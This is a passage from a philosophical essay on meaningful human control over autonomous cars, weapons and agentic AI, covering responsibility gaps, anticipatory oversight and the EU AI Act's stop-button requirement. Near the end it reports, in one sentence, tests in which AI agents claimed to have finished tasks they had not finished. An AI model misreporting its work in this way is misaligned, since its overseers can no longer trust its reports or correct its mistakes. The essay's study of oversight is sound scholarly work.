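This seems right, and it matters for cars that predict what their passengers want. Suppose the commuter's car has learned that she likes to stop at a bakery on Fridays. One Friday it moves into the exit lane half a minute before she decides to go. The car did what she wanted, but her decision came too late to control the lane change. If she had decided against the bakery, the car would already have been in the exit lane. Moore would probably not count this as control either, because a habit does not make a decision inevitable. The commuter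 may have some control if she switched the prediction feature on and knew how it worked, but in that case an earlier decision of hers caused the lane change.

### Controlling an identical copy

Moore also applies his view to Newcomb's problem. A player may take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he foresaw that she would take only that one, and nothing if he foresaw that she would take both. Moore recommends taking one box, because he thinks her choice controls the earlier prediction. Sartorio recommends taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed. The player could have influenced the prediction only by doing something beforehand, such as swallowing a pill that would make her choose one box.

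The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past*, defends non-causal control with a different example. He asks the reader to imagine being a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of the system and takes the copy far away. Both receive exactly the same inputs, and each can either send the other a million dollars or keep a much smaller sum. Because the two systems are identical, they will make the same choice. Carlsmith concludes that each can control what the other does without affecting it at all, and finds this very strange.

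By Woodward's test there is no causal link here, because a clean change to one system's choice would leave the other system as it was. Carlsmith can accept this, since he says the control isn't causal. The disagreement is over whether "control" is the right word. According to *Notes on can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, the algorithm does the controlling, not any single copy of it. In a comment on the essay, Vladimir Nesov similarly suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm that all the copies carry out. On this view the copies match because they share that algorithm, much as two cars with the same software brake alike.

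Even if Carlsmith is right, his example is little help to people who want to control their cars. The argument requires a perfect copy with identical inputs, and a commuter is nothing like a copy of her car's software. A company could train a car to imitate her driving, but then her driving would have caused the car's behaviour in the ordinary way. An exact copy of her would also be as tired and distracted as she is, and most buyers would not want that.

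Carlsmith is also asking how it makes sense to choose, whereas the Delft philosophers are asking who is answerable for what a machine does. A person might reasonably consider her copy's likely choice when deciding whether to send the money. It would be much odder to blame her for a crash on the other side of the world because her copy had made the same mistake she did.

### What engineers leave undone

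Sartorio rejects Moore's examples but accepts one of his conclusions, that a causal theory of action need not require causation in every case. Suppose someone has an itch and doesn't scratch it because she intends not to. Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can be a cause or an effect, since nothing happens when a person doesn't scratch. Sartorio thinks we need not settle this to know that the omission was intentional. It is enough that the person's intention explains why she didn't scratch, whether or not the explanation is strictly causal.

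This is the best reply to the dilemma, because many failures of control over machines are omissions. The designers of the Uber car that crashed had not programmed it to alert its operator. On Woodward's account, that omission was a cause, just as a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because acting would have changed the result in each case. On a rival account, a continuous process must connect a cause to its effect and pass on something physical, such as energy. A missing alert or missing water passes on nothing, so on this account it causes nothing. Someone who holds this account can say that the designers had non-causal control over whether the operator received a warning.

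The dilemma as stated therefore depends on Woodward's account of causation, but we can restate it without the word "cause": either a person's reasons make a difference to what the machine does, or they don't. The designers' reasons made a difference whichever account of causation is right, but the commuter's wish for a low speed near the school made none under any theory of omissions.

Sartorio's position also doesn't support the idea that a reason explains whatever it fits. The person with the itch refrained *because* of her intention not to scratch. If she had been holding two heavy bags and couldn't have scratched, her intention would have fitted what happened without explaining it. Mecacci and colleagues can reasonably say that explanation matters for responsibility, but a reason that played no part in what a car did doesn't explain it, even if it makes the car's behaviour look reasonable.

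### The power of a thermostat

Omissions also lead the French philosopher Cyrille Michon (not the psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into three levels) to deny that control is a causal notion. In *Contrôle non causal* (2025), a summary of a talk on free will, he argues that control must cover what people fail to do as well as what they do, and that it essentially involves alternative possibilities. He says a thermostat controls the temperature because it can change what a heater does when it receives new information.

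He is a libertarian about free will, meaning he thinks people are sometimes free but could not be if earlier events determined everything they did. He uses his account of control against Frankfurt, along with an example David Kaplan devised. In this variant of Fischer's drowning-child case, someone would have released sharks from a pen if the man had swum out to help. The sharks play no part in what happens, but the man still does not seem responsible for failing to save the child, which suggests that alternatives matter, at least for omissions.

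Cyrille Michon's account doesn't much help defenders of the non-causal reading. Their theory grew out of guidance control, which Fischer designed to do without alternatives, whereas alternatives are central to Michon's account. His thermostat is in control even while it isn't switching the heater on or off, so control in his sense doesn't require causing anything at the moment. But the thermostat has that control because it could switch the heater on or off, which is a power to cause changes. His "non-causal" control is therefore very close to the capacity to intervene. The commuter lacks this power over her car's speed near the school, but a company that can send the car new software tonight has it.

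## 2022 to 2026: Whose control it is, and control exercised in advance

A company that can change a car's speed tonight has some control over it. But the commuter, the road authority and the local parents may all want cars to go slowly near a school, and a car that does so responds to reasons they all share. Anyone who defines control as responsiveness to reasons has to explain why this puts one of them in control and not the others.

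### Reasons that belong to everyone

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) starts from an ambiguity in the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to do it, which on Davidson's account is a belief together with a desire. Veluwenkamp's example is Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one.

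The Delft philosophers and engineers mostly described tracking in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because much of the theory's appeal comes from accounts of human responsibility, which concern normative reasons. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on her motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons to stop.

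Suppose the commuter wants her car to hurry past the school because she wrongly thinks the holidays have started. The car will hurry if it tracks her motivating reasons but slow down if it tracks normative reasons. Most people would prefer the car that slows down, but it is less obvious that she controls it.

Veluwenkamp turns this doubt into an argument with three premises.

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a machine causes harm.
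2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone. If a man should visit a woman because she is his mother, his reason is agent-relative, but if he should visit her because it would produce happiness, his reason is agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, no moral reasons belong to a car's operator but not to its designer, so we can't tell which of them is responsible from the fact that the car tracks the right reasons.

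One response is to reject utilitarianism and every other theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp considers this a serious drawback, and it may not solve the problem. Suppose the engineer and the commuter each have a separate, agent-relative duty not to kill anyone. Both duties require the car to brake for a pedestrian, so a car that brakes fits both equally well. Another response is to go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then the accounts of human responsibility no longer support the theory.

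Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise. We would then use tracking only to judge whether a machine responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone to identify who is responsible for it.

### Three attempts to find the person

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a September 2026 paper about software agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, replies to Veluwenkamp by appealing to roles. Its main example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence. She has to keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to an institution, and make time for students because she supervises them. Even if these duties ultimately rest on reasons everyone shares, the agent receives them as duties of her position, so by tracking them it tracks her reasons.

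The reply works for her because nobody else holds her position, and the paper accepts that this limits the theory to cases like hers. The car is harder to settle because the engineer, the regulator and the company that runs the service all have roles that require them to protect pedestrians. We may be able to determine from their roles who has to answer for a crash, but then tracking adds little.

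Alasti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a machine can track reasons that belong to nobody, provided that somebody takes responsibility for the mechanism that tracks them. In ordinary human action, both the mechanism and the reasons are the person's own, but Alasti thinks one of the two is enough for an autonomous machine. On this view, taking responsibility is a social process in which people come to believe that the machine is someone's. These people may have no direct causal role in what it does.

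That last point is a weakness, because a carmaker could appoint a "responsible person" who accepts the title but can't change anything. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) offers a better model. It argues that people can reasonably take responsibility for something they don't yet control, as Greta Thunberg did with climate change, and then try to gain control over it. A carmaker's responsible person would then begin by demanding the power to recall the cars.

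According to Veluwenkamp, the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed in 2018 that we think of people as supervisors of autonomous systems and use philosophical accounts of collaboration to understand the relationship. A supervisor can be responsible for a subordinate's work even when the subordinate acts for reasons that everyone shares.

In *A New Control Problem?* (2022), Nyholm also asks whether more control is always better. Self-control is widely considered a virtue, but wanting complete control over another person is wrong. He thinks that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. Few people worry about dominating a car, but his question is still useful here because answering it means saying what the control is for. The road authority may be the right controller if the purpose is to protect pedestrians, and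 the passenger may be if the purpose is to let people go where they like.

### When the reasons run out

Even if everyone agreed on whose reasons a machine should track, those reasons might not settle what it should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, takes an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better than the other, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't. An officer responding to a mutiny or a doctor choosing which of two patients gets an organ can face the same difficulty. Kozlovski argues that such cases have no best option, so no amount of information or computing power would reveal one.

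Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, since these are often the reasons that leave the choice open. Kozlovski also doubts that machines should always follow them. For example, should a car refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino with his child's college fund? Engineers could draw up a "moral operational design domain", a set of limits that might stop the car from judging its passengers' destinations. But hard choices would remain within those limits.

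Kozlovski objects that the proximity scale may require a number for every reason, when no unit exists for comparing, say, justice with deterrence. This is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who mainly wanted to put reasons in order. But they ordered reasons by closeness to the car's behaviour rather than by importance, and this ordering doesn't resolve conflicts between two equally distal reasons.

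These open choices may partly answer Veluwenkamp. Suppose the commuter's car can take either a residential street or a longer main road, and the reasons everyone shares don't favour either. Whoever chooses the street then makes a difference that the shared reasons did not, much as the engineer's old wish affected the speed near the school. That choice is a good place to look for control, but an engineer may have made it years ago by accepting a default setting, without realising there was anything to choose.

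The doctor needs to know about such choices too. If a computer recommends patient A and the explanation mentions only A's age, she doesn't know why age outweighed everything that favoured patient B. She can't properly justify the decision to B's family, even though she could have rejected the recommendation.

### From gaps in responsibility to gaps in control

Veluwenkamp's preferred solution relies on tracing alone to find the responsible person. He and Frank Hindriks have since argued that the search for someone to blame, though often worthwhile, distracts from a more important problem. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its operation possible; the car without pedals has enablers but no operators.

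They deny that responsibility gaps exist. By their definition, a gap exists only if blame is fitting for what a machine did but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They argue that these conditions contradict each other, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

This argument depends heavily on the definition. A victim's family might accept that nobody deserves blame for a particular death and still object to a company selling machines that regularly cause such deaths. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge that other definitions can be useful, and their practical advice doesn't depend on the contradiction. They think philosophers stop looking for a responsible person too early because they overlook people who are indirectly to blame, such as a saboteur or a negligent engineer. A company also can't escape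 blame by deliberately using a machine to cause harm, because it is to blame for that plan.

Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when the sun dazzles a sober and careful driver. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that people resist this conclusion about machines because they compare machines with adults. Sparrow, for example, noted that a human soldier who did what an autonomous weapon might do would face a war-crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a young child is a better comparison, since a child is not yet a full moral agent and today's machines presumably aren't moral agents either.

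The real problem, in their view, is a control gap. A machine has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and so it exposes people to an unacceptable risk. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human driver. A machine can have a control gap for years without causing an accident. The 2016 Tesla probably had one well before it crashed.

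Enablers have a duty to close these gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do it.

| Way to close the gap | What it involves | Does it need a person who can intervene during operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | The machine itself recognises moral reasons and acts on them | No |
| Meaningful human control | Operators understand the machine and can correct it | Yes |
| Safety engineering | Barriers prevent accidents or limit the damage | No |
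| Social control | Rules restrict where and how people use the machine, such as keeping drones away from built-up areas | No |

Three of the four leave out live intervention, and the last two still rely on people to change how the machine behaves or where it operates. But the control in a "control gap" belongs to the machine. Engineers could close the gap by building an extremely safe car that no human can stop. Their duty makes them answerable for the risk, but it may leave nobody in control of the car at a given moment.

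### Handing over control to get more of it

Di Nucci, who drew a lesson from Frankfurt's coasting driver, also writes about control through delegation. In a 2021 passage that van de Poel and Sand quote, he says that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He argues that software controls cars better than people do, so people who really care about control should let the software drive.

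The paradox Di Nucci describes is less puzzling if we say who controls what. A city that lets software drive may gain control over the number of road deaths, while its residents lose control of the steering. Whether the residents also gain any control depends on whether they have a say in what the city does.

Delegation can also turn into neglect. Van de Poel and Sand use Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. A person must satisfy herself that some process will bring the result about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it isn't. Goodin was describing responsibility, but his conditions are also a good test of whether someone who delegates a task still controls it. A carmaker that tests its cars carefully but never looks at them again meets only the first condition. To pass the test, it must also follow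 the cars' performance and correct their faults.

### A weapon that nobody can recall

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks much less checking can be enough. He defends the use of some "off the loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. Following Sean Welsh, he distinguishes the firing loop, in which a weapon carries out its rules, from the policy loop, in which people set those rules. He argues that people need to be only in the policy loop.

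One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farms and building sites, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can also set it to switch off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and program it not to strike anything with certain markings. Some limits are physical, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Each limit rules out some outcomes she does not want.

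Wood points out that a strict demand for direct human control over every attack would also rule out existing missile defences, which often have to act without waiting for a person. He adds that the Delft theory requires too much of machines. For example, a thermostat may keep his office cool when a colleague with a medical condition needs it warm. The thermostat doesn't track this moral reason, but Wood says he still controls it and has forgotten his colleague.

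Wood calls the commander's weapon a "will-extending" system, because she decides what to destroy, understands the weapon and uses it to carry out her decision. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the decision itself. His main example is software that recommends targets. An analyst may approve every strike and still only be following the recommendations. On Wood's view, then, someone who can stop every attack may have less meaningful control than someone who can't stop any.

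Douer and Meyer's calculations support part of this, since an operator whose information is much worse than the machine's contributes very little to the decisions. But the analyst might still prevent an obvious blunder, whereas the commander can't once she has launched the weapon. Wood also accepts that good design and training can make target recommendations useful to the people who use them.

His idea of control is sometimes too weak to be of much use. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is merely using it negligently. But the man doesn't control where the bullets land, which is presumably what matters to the people nearby, and the campaigners who first asked for "meaningful" control wanted more than this.

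### When conditions change after launch

Suppose the commander launches her weapon at ten at night, when the farmers in the area are normally in bed. At 10.20 a river floods, and they drive out on their tractors to rescue their animals. A scout reports this by radio, but the weapon will keep searching for another forty minutes and nobody can recall it.

Wood would probably say that the commander still has control, because the attack follows from her decision and she knew that something might go wrong. He notes that circumstances can change even between the firing of a bullet and the moment it hits. But a bullet usually lands within seconds, too soon for anyone to learn anything useful. The commander has learned exactly what she needed to know forty minutes before the attack. On the interventionist conception, she controlled the launch at ten but controls nothing at 10.20, which seems to describe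 her position more accurately. As Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say, she may still be responsible for any deaths if the risk was too high.

The length of the mission makes a large difference. Suppose that in every ten minutes there is a 1 per cent chance of some event that makes the commander's limits unsafe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such event is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

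where *n* is the number of ten-minute periods. That is 1 per cent for a ten-minute mission, about 6 per cent for an hour and about 76 per cent for a day. The 1 per cent is invented, and an empty desert may stay the same for a week. But limits that work well for an hour can easily fail over a day.

Wood agrees that precautions have to increase with the distance and time between launch and impact. He also excludes weapons that learn in the field, because his argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the programs the weapons run.

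The army could add a radio link for recalling the weapon, but an enemy might block or imitate the signal. A carmaker has a similar problem, since a criminal would want a link that can stop every car in a city. There may be good reasons to leave the link out, but the people who do so give up some control and should count that as a drawback of the design.

### Instructions for a secretary

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also moves most control to before a machine acts, but it keeps a way for people to intervene. The research leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose most of the time the agent was supposed to save her, and if she reviewed only general patterns afterwards, she could easily miss a serious mistake.

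The paper proposes that she write a "normative agenda" setting out what the agent should achieve, what it may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the results. The new approach puts more effort into planning, teaching, and learning, and reserves intervention for the cases specified in the agenda.

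Inspection matters because some harms are visible only across several decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. The research leader may never have written down that students take priority, and may realise how much she cares about this only when she sees the whole week.

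For this to work, the agenda has to express reasons that allow for exceptions, the research leader has to be able to read the agent's records, and her changes have to take effect promptly. The paper recommends postponing the use of high-risk agents that cannot meet these requirements, and suggests that current agents do not meet them. It cites tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished, which a supervisor who relies on the agent's own account could easily miss.

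The research leader is in a better position than the commander if conditions change. When her institution tightens its rules, she can revise the agenda or stop the agent. If she is asleep, the agent may still hand back a request that seems too unusual or too risky. But this safeguard depends on the machine detecting that something is unusual. A similar rule might not have saved the farmers, because the weapon's sensors could have registered their heavy machinery as ordinary tanks.

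The paper also says that she must answer for harm within her area of responsibility even if she did everything right, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering means explaining herself, and she escapes blame if she has a good justification or excuse. This is a sensible way to handle accidents nobody could have foreseen. The same rule could require the commander to answer to the farmers' families, but it would give her no way to protect the farmers at 10.20.

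The paper acknowledges that anticipatory oversight can produce an illusion of control. For example, a busy research leader might write a well-written agenda and sign off on every inspection without ever changing anything.

### Causal power and the stop button

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, put more emphasis on what an overseer can change. They say she needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit her role. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both this paper and the 2026 one, and the two accounts are compatible up to a point, since someone can have causal power over a system by setting its rules, without using a brake pedal. But both papers treat oversight as a way to reduce risks while a system is in use. The commander planned the attack,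 but she isn't overseeing it, because she has no causal power over her weapon during the hour when it might kill someone.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses it to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

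Article 14 covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring. The research leader's agent would probably not be high-risk while it only handled her correspondence, but it might be if it started to sort job applications. The Act excludes purely military systems, and cars come under separate EU approval rules, so Article 14 does not directly govern the commander's weapon or the commuter's car. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

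*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that its approach fits Article 14, because the agenda tells the agent when to hand back control and separate safeguards can stop it. This seems right as long as the safeguards work. Article 14 also calls for oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context, which gives designers some flexibility. But a high-risk system that nobody could stop after launch would have trouble meeting the requirement, however carefully its users had limited it beforehand.

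A stop button cannot undo what has already happened. If the research leader halts her agent a second after it sends an unpublished manuscript to a journalist, the journalist will still have the manuscript. To prevent that mistake, she would have needed a rule against sending it.
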